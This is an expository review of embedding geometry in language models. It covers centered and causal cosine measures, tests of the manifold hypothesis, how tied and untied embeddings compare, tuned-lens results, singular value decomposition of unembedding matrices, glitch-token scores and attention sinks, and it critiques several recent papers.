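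The theory then assumes that vectors near a given token lie close to a smooth, curved surface. Over a small displacement t, the surface bends away from its tangent plane by an amount proportional to t². Gradients along the plane are therefore larger than gradients perpendicular to it, and the ratio between them grows as t shrinks. Training first strengthens the response to directions along the plane, which makes later gradients favour them more.

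To test this, the paper took ten models and found the directions in which the layers' vectors varied most early in training. Early gradients were typically several times stronger per dimension along these directions than along an equal number of perpendicular ones, and often more than ten times stronger. The effect was usually weaker late in training.

However, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products of its input vectors and error signals, so it tends to be large in whichever directions the inputs vary most, whether or not the vectors lie on a curved surface. The comparison directions had less variation by design, so the experiment doesn't isolate the proposed cause. It also mostly measures vectors inside the layers, which gives little direct evidence about the rows of W_E and W_U.

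### Whether the shift harms the model

In exact arithmetic, adding the same vector to every token's vector in W_U doesn't change a trained model's predictions if nothing else changes. In a tied model, this also shifts the embeddings that the layers receive as input.

*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) shows that the shift can still destabilize training. The average logit is the dot product of the average row and the final vector, so a long average row can make all the logits large. Computers round large numbers more coarsely. If one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128, the first token has a probability of 14.2%, but rounding 128.5 to 128 lowers it to 9.1%.

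Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates. Ordinary models diverged at high learning rates, with or without tied embeddings. Subtracting the average output row after every training step prevented significant instability. It worked better than z-loss, a common penalty on large logits, and about as well as capping the logits.

The evidence on prediction quality is mixed. Gao and colleagues added a penalty on cosine similarity between rows and improved perplexity by 2.0 points on WikiText-2, a small dataset. Yu and colleagues weakened the push on rare rows, which cut the perplexity of rare tokens from 439 to 75 but left overall perplexity at 15.51. The number of different rare tokens in the model's generated text also rose from 91 to 345, compared with 300 in human text. But this method changes how the model learns rare tokens, so these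 results don't show that the shift itself caused the original model's weaker performance. In the 2.6-billion-parameter models, Coupled Adam raised the loss slightly with less training text and lowered it by 0.002 with more, based on one run of each.

### Raw cosine, centered cosine and the causal inner product

Raw cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, which is arbitrary for W_U, so centered cosine is the better default. With m as the average row, it is

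cos(u − m, v − m) = (u − m) · (v − m) / (‖u − m‖ ‖v − m‖).

Centering also helps to find related tokens in W_E.

Centering doesn't correct an uneven spread, so if the rows vary ten times as much in one direction as in any other, that direction can dominate the centered cosine. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose a measure that corrects for this. They note that the logits depend only on dot products between output rows and final vectors. Doubling one coordinate of every row and halving it in every final vector changes no logit, but it changes the angles between rows. Allowing such rescaling goes beyond the rotations that leave a whole transformer unchanged, because it ignores how the layers and the normalization produce the final vector.

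Their causal inner product of two vectors a and b is

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b,

where C is the covariance matrix of W_U's rows, the average of (u − m)(u − m)ᵀ over the vocabulary. Here a and b are differences between rows, such as "cats" minus "cat", so the average row cancels. To compare two tokens instead, an analyst can use their centered rows. The inverse of C shrinks directions in which the rows vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little.

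The formula above is meant to make concepts perpendicular when they can vary freely of each other, as language and grammatical number can. The derivation assumes that such concepts are independent across the vocabulary, so knowing the language of a randomly drawn token should not help us predict its number. This assumption does not determine the scale of each concept, so Park and colleagues choose the scales that give the formula.

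For example, take four output rows that average to zero: (3, 1) for "cat", (1, −1) for "cats", (−1, 1) for the French "chat" and (−3, −1) for "chats". Going from French to English adds (4, 0), and going from plural to singular adds (2, 2). These directions are 45 degrees apart, with an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.71. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

C = [[5, 1], [1, 1]] and C⁻¹ = ¼ [[1, −1], [−1, 5]].

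Multiplying C⁻¹ by (2, 2) gives (0, 2), whose dot product with (4, 0) is 0. The two concepts are now perpendicular.

This works because all four combinations occur equally often. If the vocabulary had no token for "chats", every French token would be singular, and the causal cosine between the two concepts would be 0.5. Real vocabularies have many such gaps. For instance, English word forms are far more likely to have their own tokens than word forms in rarer languages.

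Park and colleagues tested the measure on Llama-2 7B with 27 concepts, whose directions they estimated from pairs of words. Most pairs of unrelated concepts had a causal inner product near zero. The ordinary dot product did almost as well, but under it the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped heavily with many unrelated concepts. In the tied model Gemma 2B, the causal inner product still captured the relations between concepts, but the ordinary dot product did not.

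But near-zero products are weak evidence in a space this large, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of only 1/√4096, or 0.016. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) made this objection to a follow-up paper by Park's group, and found similar perpendicular patterns in cases where they should have been meaningless. A better test is whether related concepts overlap more than unrelated ones.

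The inverse covariance can also magnify noise. A direction with a hundredth of another's variance counts a hundred times as much, even if its variation is left over from random initialization. C weights all rows equally, so untrained and very rare tokens affect it as much as common ones.

| Measure | What it corrects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | Row length | Depends on the average row |
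| Centered cosine | Row length and the shift | Directions with large spread dominate |
| Causal inner product, scaled to a cosine | Row length, the shift and uneven spread | Can magnify noise, and assumes independent concepts |

### Whether tokens lie on a smooth surface

All three measures compare tokens along straight lines. Many data analysis methods instead assume that the points lie on a manifold, a smooth surface that looks flat up close, like the Earth's. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested this assumption on the input matrices of four models.

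Their test counts how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a surface with k dimensions and little curvature, the count grows in proportion to r^k, so

log(count) = k log(r) + constant.

On a flat sheet, doubling the distance from a token quadruples the number of tokens within that distance. More generally, on a k-dimensional manifold, plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the distance gives a line with slope k. If the slope changes significantly at a threshold of p = 0.001, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis at that token.

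A second test allows a looser structure called a fiber bundle, which can have extra dimensions at short distances, like a sheet with some thickness. In a fiber bundle, the slope may fall with distance but not rise, so the test rejects this structure only if the slope rises significantly.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Smallest manifold p-value | Fiber bundle rejections (short, long distances) |
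|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 12, 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0, 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1, 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0, 0 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis at only about 0.1% of tokens. Without a correction for the number of tests, a threshold of 0.001 would produce about that many rejections by chance (50 in GPT-2 and 32 in Mistral). Robinson and colleagues report that their smallest p-values account for multiple testing, and those values are far too small to be due to chance. The test gives good evidence that a few irregular points exist, but not that they are common. It also doesn't confirm the hypothesis at the other tokens, since a failure to reject it is uninformative.

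A rejection can also mean that the surface is smooth but sharply curved. Robinson and colleagues had to estimate the range of distances over which curvature wouldn't matter, and did so by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens.

Robinson and colleagues argue more broadly that the tokens don't form a single manifold, because a manifold has the same dimension everywhere and the estimated dimension varies widely between tokens. At short distances in GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens have estimates of 20 or less and a quarter have 531 or more. Many irregular tokens are word fragments or can only begin a word. Some of those that fail the test of the fiber bundle hypothesis, such as "affect" and "monitor", have several meanings or grammatical roles. They predict that responses will be less stable when prompts contain irregular tokens, but leave experiments to future work.

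### Nearest-neighbour lists and two-dimensional maps

A list of nearest neighbours needs only the distances between pairs of tokens, so it doesn't require a manifold. But the large dimensions in GPT-2 make the order of the list sensitive to small changes in how distance is measured. At the median estimate of 389 for short distances, the number of tokens within a given distance doubles when that distance grows by 0.2%. A token's tenth and twentieth neighbours could then be almost equally far away, and a slightly different measure could swap them.

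*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) also finds that the local dimension varies between tokens, and that tokens with a low dimension more often have neighbours with related meanings. It reports that different language models often arrange their tokens in similar relative orientations, so a neighbour that recurs across separately trained models is less likely to be an accident.

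Before listing a token's nearest neighbours, an analyst should set aside untrained tokens and center the rows. Printing the neighbours' similarity scores alongside the typical score for random pairs shows how much the top neighbours stand out. If the list changes completely between centered cosine and the causal inner product, it is weak evidence that the tokens are related in meaning.

Two-dimensional maps lose much more information. A plane can hold at most three points that are all equally far from one another, while a space with 4,096 dimensions can hold 4,097, so no flat map can preserve the distances between thousands of tokens that are all about equally far apart.

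t-SNE, a popular mapping method, gives up on most distances and tries to keep each point's close neighbours near it. The size of a cluster on the map and the gap between two clusters therefore mean little, and the picture can change with the random start and with the number of neighbours the analyst chooses. UMAP, a similar method, explicitly fits a manifold. Robinson and colleagues warn that such methods return a smooth structure even for data that don't come from one, because fitting a surface doesn't test whether it exists. UMAP's own developers advise that it may be a poor choice when the global structure matters most.

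A linear projection avoids some of these distortions but can hide differences along the directions it leaves out. It also includes the rows' common shift unless the analyst centers them first. Gao and colleagues drew their narrow cone by projecting uncentered rows onto two singular directions, so their plot couldn't distinguish a common shift from a narrow spread. An analyst can check a cluster that appears on a map by comparing distances within and outside the group in all d dimensions, using tokens of similar frequency as the control.

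## How the input and output matrices differ

A token's embedding row has to give the layers useful information about the token the model has just read, while its unembedding row has to distinguish it from other candidates for the next position. The short essay *Why not tie embeddings?* gives the example of "William", after which the model should predict "Shakespeare" and has little reason to predict "William" again.

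Two tokens may need similar rows in one matrix but different rows in the other. The words "a" and "an" occur after much the same text, so we would expect their output rows to be similar. But "an" comes before a vowel sound, so their input rows have to give the layers different information about the next word. We would expect "am" and "are" to have similar input rows but different output rows, because they come before similar words but follow different subjects.

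In *Leviathan*, Batley and Saha (2026) hypothesize that input rows work best when related tokens have nearby vectors, whereas the output matrix is a classifier that has to separate every token from all the others. A tied model has to use the same matrix for both purposes.

### Why a token's two rows are nearly perpendicular

Guha compared each token's input and output rows in several untied models and found them largely perpendicular. In the untied version of OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.012. After they fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other, the average rose to 0.574.

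These results don't conflict, because the raw cosine compares the directions of one token's input and output rows and doesn't measure whether the two matrices arrange the vocabulary in the same way. Suppose a model's input rows are those of the toy W_E from the first section, and its output rows are the same rows rotated by 90 degrees. Every token's input row is then perpendicular to its output row. For "cat", the two rows are (2, 1) and (−1, 2). But "cat" and "dog" have a cosine similarity of 0.89 in both matrices, and rotating the output rows back makes the matrices identical.

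Within one model, the raw cosine still has a limited use, because its sign shows whether the direct path from embedding to unembedding raises or lowers a token's own score. Text seldom repeats a token immediately, so there is no reason to expect a high value. Between two separately trained models, the raw cosine means almost nothing, because rotating the residual stream of either model would change the cosine without changing any prediction.

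To compare the arrangements, Lopardo and colleagues first align the matrices. If a_j and b_j are the rows of token j in the two matrices, they look for the d by d matrix M that minimizes

Σ_j ‖a_j M − b_j‖²,

then average the cosine similarity of a_j M and b_j over all tokens. They do this in three ways. The first leaves the rows unchanged, so M is the identity. The second allows only a rotation or reflection. The third allows any linear map, which can also stretch some directions and shrink others.

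Fitting a map can produce some agreement even between unrelated matrices. With about 50,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, as in OLMo-1B, two random matrices would score about 0.17 after the best rotation and 0.20 after the best linear map, if the same tokens are used for fitting and scoring. A direction shared by all rows of a matrix can raise the score further, because a map that only sends one average row to the other already gives a positive cosine. Still, 0.574 is far above the random level. Its square is 0.33, so a mapped input row accounts for about a third of the squared length of the output row, which means the two matrices have related but clearly different arrangements.

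### What a tied matrix resembles

Lopardo and colleagues compared three pairs of models to find out whether a tied matrix is more like an untied model's input matrix or its output matrix. The developers of OLMo-1B released a tied version in February 2024 and an untied one with the same core architecture in July. GPT-Neo 2.7B is tied and Pythia 2.8B is untied, and both were trained on the Pile dataset. The third pair is the tied Qwen3-4B and the untied Qwen3-8B.

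The measure in the last column of the table does not require aligning the two matrices. For each token, it is the share of the ten nearest neighbours in one matrix that are also among the ten nearest in the other.

| Models | Matrices compared | No alignment | Rotation | Linear map | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Untied output and tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 | 73.3% |
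| | Untied input and tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 | 49.6% |
| | Untied input and untied output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 | 45.5% |
| GPT-Neo and Pythia | Untied output and tied | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.637 | 40.8% |
| | Untied input and tied | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.507 | 37.2% |
| | Untied input and untied output | −0.001 | 0.456 | 0.518 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 | Untied output and tied | | | | 71.0% |
| | Untied input and tied | | | | 36.6% |
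| | Untied input and untied output | | | | 36.6% |

In all three pairs, the tied matrix is closer to the untied output matrix than to the untied input matrix. In OLMo-1B, the linear map gives 0.719 for the output matrix and 0.525 for the input matrix.

None of the pairs isolates the effect of tying. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of their dataset. GPT-Neo and Pythia have different tokenizers, so the neighbour comparison covers only 36,938 shared tokens. Pythia's two matrices share more neighbours with each other than either shares with GPT-Neo's matrix, which suggests that other differences between the models matter more than tying. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the 4B and 8B models both have 36 layers, but the 8B model's rows have more entries, so no rotation can align the two models' rows. Their training data are not public and may differ.

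These differences can't easily explain the main result, because each test compares one tied matrix with two matrices from the same untied model. Input rows also keep more of their random starting values, which is a more serious problem because it would lower their similarity to any other matrix. By the end of Pythia 1B's training, the average cosine similarity between a row and its starting value was 0.32 for the input matrix and 0.21 for the output matrix. Some of the gap may therefore come from noise in the input rows.

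### Why output gradients dominate

Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, predicted this resemblance from the gradients. At each position in the text, a tied matrix gets an input gradient only in the row of the token just read, so the output gradient alone updates all the other rows.

They tested the prediction on recurrent networks. For each matrix, they computed the similarities of many pairs of words, then measured how well the rankings of these pairs correlated between matrices. This method doesn't require aligning the matrices, since each similarity involves only one matrix. In the larger network, the correlation with the tied matrix was 0.77 for the untied output matrix and 0.45 for the untied input matrix. The two untied matrices correlated at only 0.16 with each other.

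Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and separately measured the gradients that reached the shared matrix from its input use and its output use. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output gradients made up about 70% of the total norm. Untied models show the same imbalance. After 20,000 steps, the output rows of the untied OLMo-1B had changed direction more than the input rows, with an average cosine similarity to their starting values of 0.56, compared with 0.87 for the input rows.

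In plots of row norm against token frequency after 10,000 steps, the tied rows also showed the same rise and fall as the untied output rows, while the norms of the untied input rows were still mostly between 0.8 and 1.0.

To test whether the imbalance causes the resemblance, Lopardo and colleagues trained the tied OLMo-1B for 10,000 steps with its input gradients multiplied by 5. They then aligned its matrix with those of the untied model at the same step.

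| Tied model | Similarity to untied input | Similarity to untied output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| Input gradients × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

Both numbers moved in the predicted direction, which supports a causal role for the gradients, but the changes are small and come from one run per setting. The input similarities are also not far above the 0.17 that random matrices would reach after a rotation. After 10,000 steps, the untied input matrix still consists mostly of its random starting values, so few other matrices could closely resemble it.

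The size of the gradients is probably not the whole explanation. If the original split was 30 to 70, multiplying the input gradients by 5 should have made them about twice as large as the output gradients, but the matrix still resembled the output matrix much more than the input matrix. The change also worsened perplexity on WikiText-2 from 35.71 to 36.64, and results on other tests were mixed.

### Early layers through the tuned lens

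If a tied matrix mostly suits prediction, the first layers may receive poor input vectors. Lopardo and colleagues looked for this effect with the tuned lens, an extension of the logit lens.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that applying W_U directly to vectors from the middle of the network often fails, because layers represent the same information in different ways. The tuned lens therefore first translates the vector h from layer ℓ:

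prediction = softmax(W_U LN(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)).

The matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ are learned separately for each layer, while the model itself stays fixed. Training adjusts them to bring the prediction as close as possible to the model's own final prediction. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ_j p_j log₂(p_j / q_j),

where p_j is the final probability of token j and q_j the probability from the lens. It is 0 when the two agree completely. If the final probabilities of two tokens are 50% each and the lens gives 75% and 25%, the divergence is 0.21 bits.

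At the input to the first layer, the divergence was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The gap narrowed in later layers. The other pairs had larger gaps. The divergence was about 17 bits in the tied GPT-Neo and 7 in the untied Pythia, and 25 in the tied Qwen3-4B and 12 in the untied Qwen3-8B. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the first layers of tied models contribute less effectively to the prediction, though they note that later layers may compensate.

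Another possible explanation is that a tied model's translators start out making a wrong prediction with high confidence, which training must first undo. In a tied model, the vector that enters the first layer is the token's own output row, so the logit lens tends to predict the input token again. With the toy W_E used for both purposes, the input "cat" has a dot product of 5 with itself, 4 with "dog" and at most 0 with the rest. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, both tied models, Belrose and colleagues found that the input token was often the top prediction in more than half the layers. They start each translator as the identity, which leaves the vector unchanged, so it initially gives the same predictions as the logit lens.

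Some of the Qwen3 translators appear not to have been fully trained. Setting A_ℓ and b_ℓ to zero gives every token in Qwen3's vocabulary the same probability, and the divergence is then at most 17.2 bits. A fully trained translator can't do worse than that, but the divergence for Qwen3-4B's was still 25 bits. The gap in this pair may therefore be partly due to how long the translators take to train. The OLMo result is better evidence of a real difference, but it doesn't show that the difference harms the model.

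### The case for and against tying

Tying first became popular because it made small recurrent networks smaller and improved their predictions. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, Press and Wolf used it to reduce a network's parameters from 66 million to 51 million and its test perplexity from 78.4 to 74.3. Perplexity on the training text rose from 37.8 to 48.5, so the tied network memorized less. They also shared one matrix among all three vocabulary tables of an English–French translation model, which cut it from 168 million to 80 million parameters without lowering its score.

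Reducing memorization helps less when models see most of their training text only once or a few times. Saving parameters still matters in small models. GPT-2's matrix has 38 million of the model's 124 million parameters, so a second one would make the model about 31% larger. *Ministral 3* (2026) gives saving parameters as its reason for tying the two matrices in its 3-billion-parameter model, which has a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens.

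Tying also worked slightly better in recent experiments on small transformers. Batley and Saha trained a tied model with 407 million parameters and an untied version with 611 million. After 8.4 billion tokens, the tied model had a loss of 2.784 and the untied one 2.801. The gap had been ten times as large early in training, so a longer run might have reversed it.

Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Onóna*, found that untying the input and output matrices raised the loss by 0.009 in a model with 142 million parameters and by 0.003 in one with 330 million. Two tied runs of the smaller model with different random seeds differed by 0.008, so these increases are weak evidence that untying does any harm. There is better evidence that the extra parameters are more useful elsewhere, because adding four layers to the larger model, which takes about as many parameters as untying, lowered the loss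 by 0.017.

A second table may fail to help because its rows for rare tokens get too little training. Batley and Saha replaced the input table with a small learned function that shares parameters between tokens, and kept a separate output matrix. At 1.2 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 2.489 to 2.402. Perplexity fell by 81% for tokens that occur less than once in ten million, and by less than 3% for the most common ones. Separate input and output vectors can therefore work well even in small models, although the gain may come from the function as much as from the separation.

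There is less direct evidence that untying improves large models than its popularity suggests. Lopardo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Chung and colleagues, in which untying raised a multilingual model's average score from 62.3% to 62.7%. The untied model had 269 million parameters during pretraining, while the tied one had 177 million. A second matrix adds proportionally little to a large model, so even a small benefit can justify it. This is consistent with the Qwen3 family, in which only the smaller models are tied. Qwen3's developers also trained on 36 trillion tokens, thousands of times as much text as in the small experiments, which gives an untied input matrix far more training.

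### How to read tied and untied models

In an untied model, which matrix to use depends on the question. The first layers may treat neighbouring tokens in W_E alike, while neighbouring tokens in W_U get similar scores. A pattern found in one matrix may not appear in the other, so it needs a separate check there.

The search for under-trained tokens also has to cover both matrices. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, searched 291 collections of open model weights for input rows shorter than one millionth that belong to tokens the tokenizer can produce. They found such rows in 67 of the 190 untied models and none of the 101 tied ones. In a sample of 979 of these tokens, 92% had output rows at least 0.3 times as long as the median, so an analyst who checked only W_U would miss most of them.

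In a tied model, a token's list of neighbours is mainly evidence about prediction. To show that a pattern matters for the input, an analyst can make separate input and output copies of the matrix and edit only the input copy. Editing a token's row in the shared matrix would also change that token's score at every position. The direct path from embedding to unembedding also needs separate treatment because it is symmetric in a tied model.

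Logit lens results from the early layers of tied models need particular care, because a high score for the input token may only reflect the row that the two matrices share. In *Rethinking Weight Tying*, Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026) say that sharing a matrix doesn't keep embedding and scoring consistent during training. They propose a form of tying that keeps the output transformation a pseudo-inverse of the input one, so that scoring undoes the embedding as far as the dimensions allow.

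Some patterns don't depend on tying. For example, *Kronecker Embeddings* reports that tokens with similar spelling cluster together in both tied and untied models. To compare matrices from different models, an analyst can correlate pair similarities or count shared neighbours, as in the tests above. If the comparison uses a fitted map, it is safer to fit the map on some tokens and score it on others. Repeating the fit with one matrix's tokens shuffled shows how high the score can get by chance.

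## Singular directions of the unembedding matrix

Cosine similarity compares tokens two at a time, so it gives no overview of a matrix with 200,000 rows. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the rows of W_U extend furthest, ranks them by strength, and gives every token a score on each. An analyst can then describe a direction by listing the tokens with the most extreme scores.

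### How SVD splits the matrix

SVD writes the matrix as a sum with one term for each direction:

W_U = σ₁ a₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ a₂ v₂ᵀ + … + σ_d a_d v_dᵀ.

Each right singular vector v_i is a direction in the residual stream, and each left singular vector a_i holds one score per token. The singular value σ_i is the factor by which the matrix scales v_i. All these vectors have length 1, and the directions v_i are perpendicular to one another.

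If w_j is the row of token j, the first direction is the unit vector v that maximizes

Σ_j (w_j · v)²,

and σ₁ is the square root of that maximum. The second direction maximizes the same sum among all directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. A token's score on a direction is the dot product of its row with the direction, divided by the singular value.

The singular directions of W_U in the toy model from the first section are (0.71, −0.71), with a singular value of 3, and (0.71, 0.71), with a singular value of 2.24.

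| Token | Row of W_U | Score on first direction | Score on second direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, −1) | 0.47 | 0 |
| cat | (2, −1) | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| dog | (1, 0) | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| sat | (0, 2) | −0.47 | 0.63 |
| ran | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.63 |

For a final vector x, the logit of token j is the sum of σ_i (v_i · x) a_i(j) over all directions i. The toy model's final vector, (0.2, 1.4), has a dot product of −0.85 with the first direction and 1.13 with the second. The logit of "sat" is therefore 3 × (−0.85) × (−0.47) + 2.24 × 1.13 × 0.63, or about 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8, as before.

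The sign of a direction is arbitrary, because reversing both v_i and a_i leaves their product unchanged. An analyst should therefore list the tokens at both ends. In the toy model, "cat" and "the" score highest on the first direction, but "sat", the token the model predicts, is at the other end.

### The strongest directions in three models

In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Hisashi Miyashita applied SVD to the output matrices of GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The analysis takes five lines of code. For each of the 30 strongest directions, Miyashita took the 20 tokens with the highest scores and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of their rows. The paper calls this average the Vocabulary Cluster Score.

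| Model | First singular value | Second singular value | Ratio | Mean cluster score | Tokens on the direction with the top cluster score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.76 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 0.14 | Punctuation and common words |
| Gemma-2-2B | 409.66 | 107.16 | 3.82 | 0.39 | Old English spellings |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.43 | 22.88 | 5.92 | 0.25 | Korean script |

The paper is inconsistent about the highest cluster scores. Its summary table gives 0.64 for Qwen, but the text lists 0.66 for another direction with Korean characters. The first direction of GPT-OSS scores 0.30 in the summary and 0.41 in a detailed list, possibly because that list shows 15 tokens per direction instead of 20. Gemma's highest score is about 0.9 throughout, so the order of the three models doesn't change.

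Old spellings with the long s (ſ), such as "itſelf" and "Monſieur", top the lists for Gemma's first, fifth and sixth directions. Printers stopped using the long s around 1800. Other Gemma directions have French plural adjectives, closing brackets from code, or adverbs such as "needlessly" and "inevitably" at the top. Most of Qwen's directions mix unrelated languages and score below 0.25.

The lists are real patterns in the weights, but their labels are open to dispute. Miyashita describes one direction in GPT-OSS, with " INTERNAL", " VALID" and " REQUIRED" near the top, as formal specification vocabulary, but its list also includes " SOME" and " LOCAL". Miyashita labels another direction, with " Instances" and " Arguments", as software engineering vocabulary, but its list also includes " Items" and " Events". Spelling and grammar describe these lists better than subject matter does. The tokens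 on the first are all in capitals, and those on the second are nearly all capitalized plurals. A third direction consists mostly of lower-case plurals, such as " pizzas" and " casinos".

### What the first direction measures

Miyashita did not center the matrices. If the average row has length m, the first singular value is at least √V × m, so a shared shift can produce a dominant first direction by itself. The four unrelated tokens from the section on the shared direction have the rows (3, 1), (4, 0), (2, 0) and (3, −1). Their singular values are 6.16 and 1.41, a ratio of 4.4, and the first singular direction is exactly the direction of the average row. Centering makes both singular values 1.41, which reduces the ratio to 1 without changing any predictions.

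Even a modest shift has this effect when the vocabulary is large. Suppose a matrix the size of Qwen2.5-1.5B's has rows of length 1, the mean of those rows is a vector of length 0.2, and the rows otherwise spread evenly over all 1,536 dimensions. The first singular value would be about 8 times as large as any other, compared with a ratio of 5.92 in the real matrix.

This undermines the paper's interpretation of the ratios as three "design philosophies". Miyashita argues that Gemma's few dominant directions make its output easier to control, and that Qwen's sharp drop reflects broad, less curated training data. Both ideas are guesses, since the paper tests neither. The paper also suggests that Google built in the concentration deliberately, but labels this unverified speculation. Its cluster scores have the same weakness as its ratios, because a shared shift raises the raw cosine similarity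 of any 20 tokens. A fair baseline would be the average similarity of 20 random tokens from the same model.

Another possible explanation for the first direction is token frequency. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) reports that the first singular direction of Llama 2's output matrix closely tracks how common each token is. GPT-OSS's list for the first direction begins with common tokens, while Gemma's begins with spellings that are rare in modern text. These could be opposite ends of similar frequency directions, since the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary and Miyashita listed only one end.

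Gemma-2-2B is also a tied model, and rare tokens in tied models often have long rows that point in similar directions. The long-s words may therefore lead the list because they are rare. Miyashita instead infers that Gemma's training data contained a substantial volume of digitized historical documents. The tokens show only that the text used to build the tokenizer contained many such words. To separate the explanations, an analyst could center the matrix, leave out other tokens that are rare in public text, match the remaining groups by frequency, and run the SVD again. If the historical spellings came first only because they are rare, their lead should weaken.

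### When singular directions mix

When two singular values are equal, their singular directions are not unique. After centering, the four-token example has the rows (0, 1) for "piano", (1, 0) for "tax", (−1, 0) for "river" and (0, −1) for "seven". SVD may return the two axes, so that one direction separates "tax" from "river" and the other separates "piano" from "seven". It may also return the diagonals, so that one direction has "piano" and "tax" at one end and "river" and "seven" at the other. Moving "piano" from (0, 1) to (0.01, 1) is enough to make SVD return the diagonals. A tiny change in the matrix can therefore completely change the token lists.

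This matters for comparing models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. In Gemma-2-2B, Miyashita found the same token lists in both versions, with cluster scores differing by less than 0.003. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top tokens for several directions changed from brackets and punctuation to Turkish, Korean and English words. Miyashita concludes that post-training "remapped" these directions.

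Qwen's singular values make that conclusion doubtful. From the second to the twentieth, they fall only from 22.88 to 14.31, an average step of less than 0.5. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far a small change to a matrix can turn a singular direction. The sine of the angle is at most roughly the size of the change divided by the gap to the nearest other singular value. A change of size 0.5 could turn Qwen's first direction by only about a quarter of a degree, because the gap there is more than 112. For a direction with a gap of 0.5, the same change makes the bound about 1, so the theorem doesn't limit the angle. Reversing a direction's sign would also replace one token list with another.

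Two checks would settle the matter. Subtracting one version's W_U from the other's shows which rows changed and by how much. An analyst can also compare the directions as a group, by measuring how much of each new direction lies in the span of the first 20 old ones. If nearly all of each new direction does, the directions have mostly mixed with one another.

Miyashita also found that several Qwen directions group tokens that Miyashita considers ethically inappropriate to publish. These tokens appeared both before and after post-training, which the paper takes as evidence that post-training doesn't remove the problem. The paper omits the tokens, but readers can check the grouping by running the same analysis on the public model. Post-training normally keeps the vocabulary, so these tokens would still have rows in the unembedding matrix whatever the chatbot had learned. How likely the chatbot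 is to produce them also depends on the transformer layers.

### A glitch-token score from SVD

Miyashita proposes finding glitch tokens with a Weighted Projection Score, which adds up a token's scores without their signs:

score of token j = Σ_i σ_i |a_i(j)|.

Since σ_i a_i(j) is the dot product of the token's output row with direction i, the score is the sum of the absolute values of the row's coordinates after a rotation. It lies between the row's length and √d times that length, so it mostly measures the row's length. In the toy model, "dog" scores 1.41 and "sat", whose row is twice as long, scores 2.83.

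The method flags tokens whose scores are more than two standard deviations below the mean. These make up 4.9% of the vocabulary in GPT-OSS-120B, 2.2% in Gemma-2-2B and 3.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In GPT-OSS, reserved tokens have the lowest scores, followed by Chinese lottery spam and a known glitch token, number 137,606. Similar spam phrases have some of the longest rows in the model's input matrix, so a token can have both an unusually long input row and an unusually short output row.

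These examples show that the score finds some suspicious tokens, but Miyashita didn't test it against a labelled set. In Gemma, the lowest-scoring tokens are mostly single characters and control characters, which Miyashita regards as redundant entries rather than true glitch tokens. An analyst who already has row norms may gain little from the extra computation.

### The weak end and attention sinks

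The right singular vectors with the smallest singular values barely affect the logits. Cancedda defined the dark space as the span of the lowest 5% of these vectors, ranked by singular value. A model could use these directions to carry information between layers without disturbing the next prediction, and the logit lens would miss most of that information.

Cancedda divided the singular directions of Llama 2 into 20 bands of equal size and removed bands from the vectors inside the model, testing on 405 English prompts with 13,268 tokens. In the 13-billion-parameter model, filtering the output of the feed-forward block in layer 3 kept the loss high until the filter let the last 5% of directions through, which suggests that the dark space holds more than noise.

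The cause was a vector at the first position of the text. Each attention head distributes a fixed total of attention across positions, even when none of them is useful to it. In that case, many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In Llama 2 13B, the layer 3 block adds a long, almost entirely dark vector at this position. The vector attracts the unneeded attention, and the last few layers remove it before the model makes its prediction.

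To test this explanation, Cancedda exchanged the filtered components between different texts instead of deleting them. The first token is the same in every text, so the exchange changed every vector except that token's. The sharp improvement from keeping the last 5% disappeared, but it came back when the filter acted only on the first token. Both results are good evidence that the sink accounts for most of the damage.

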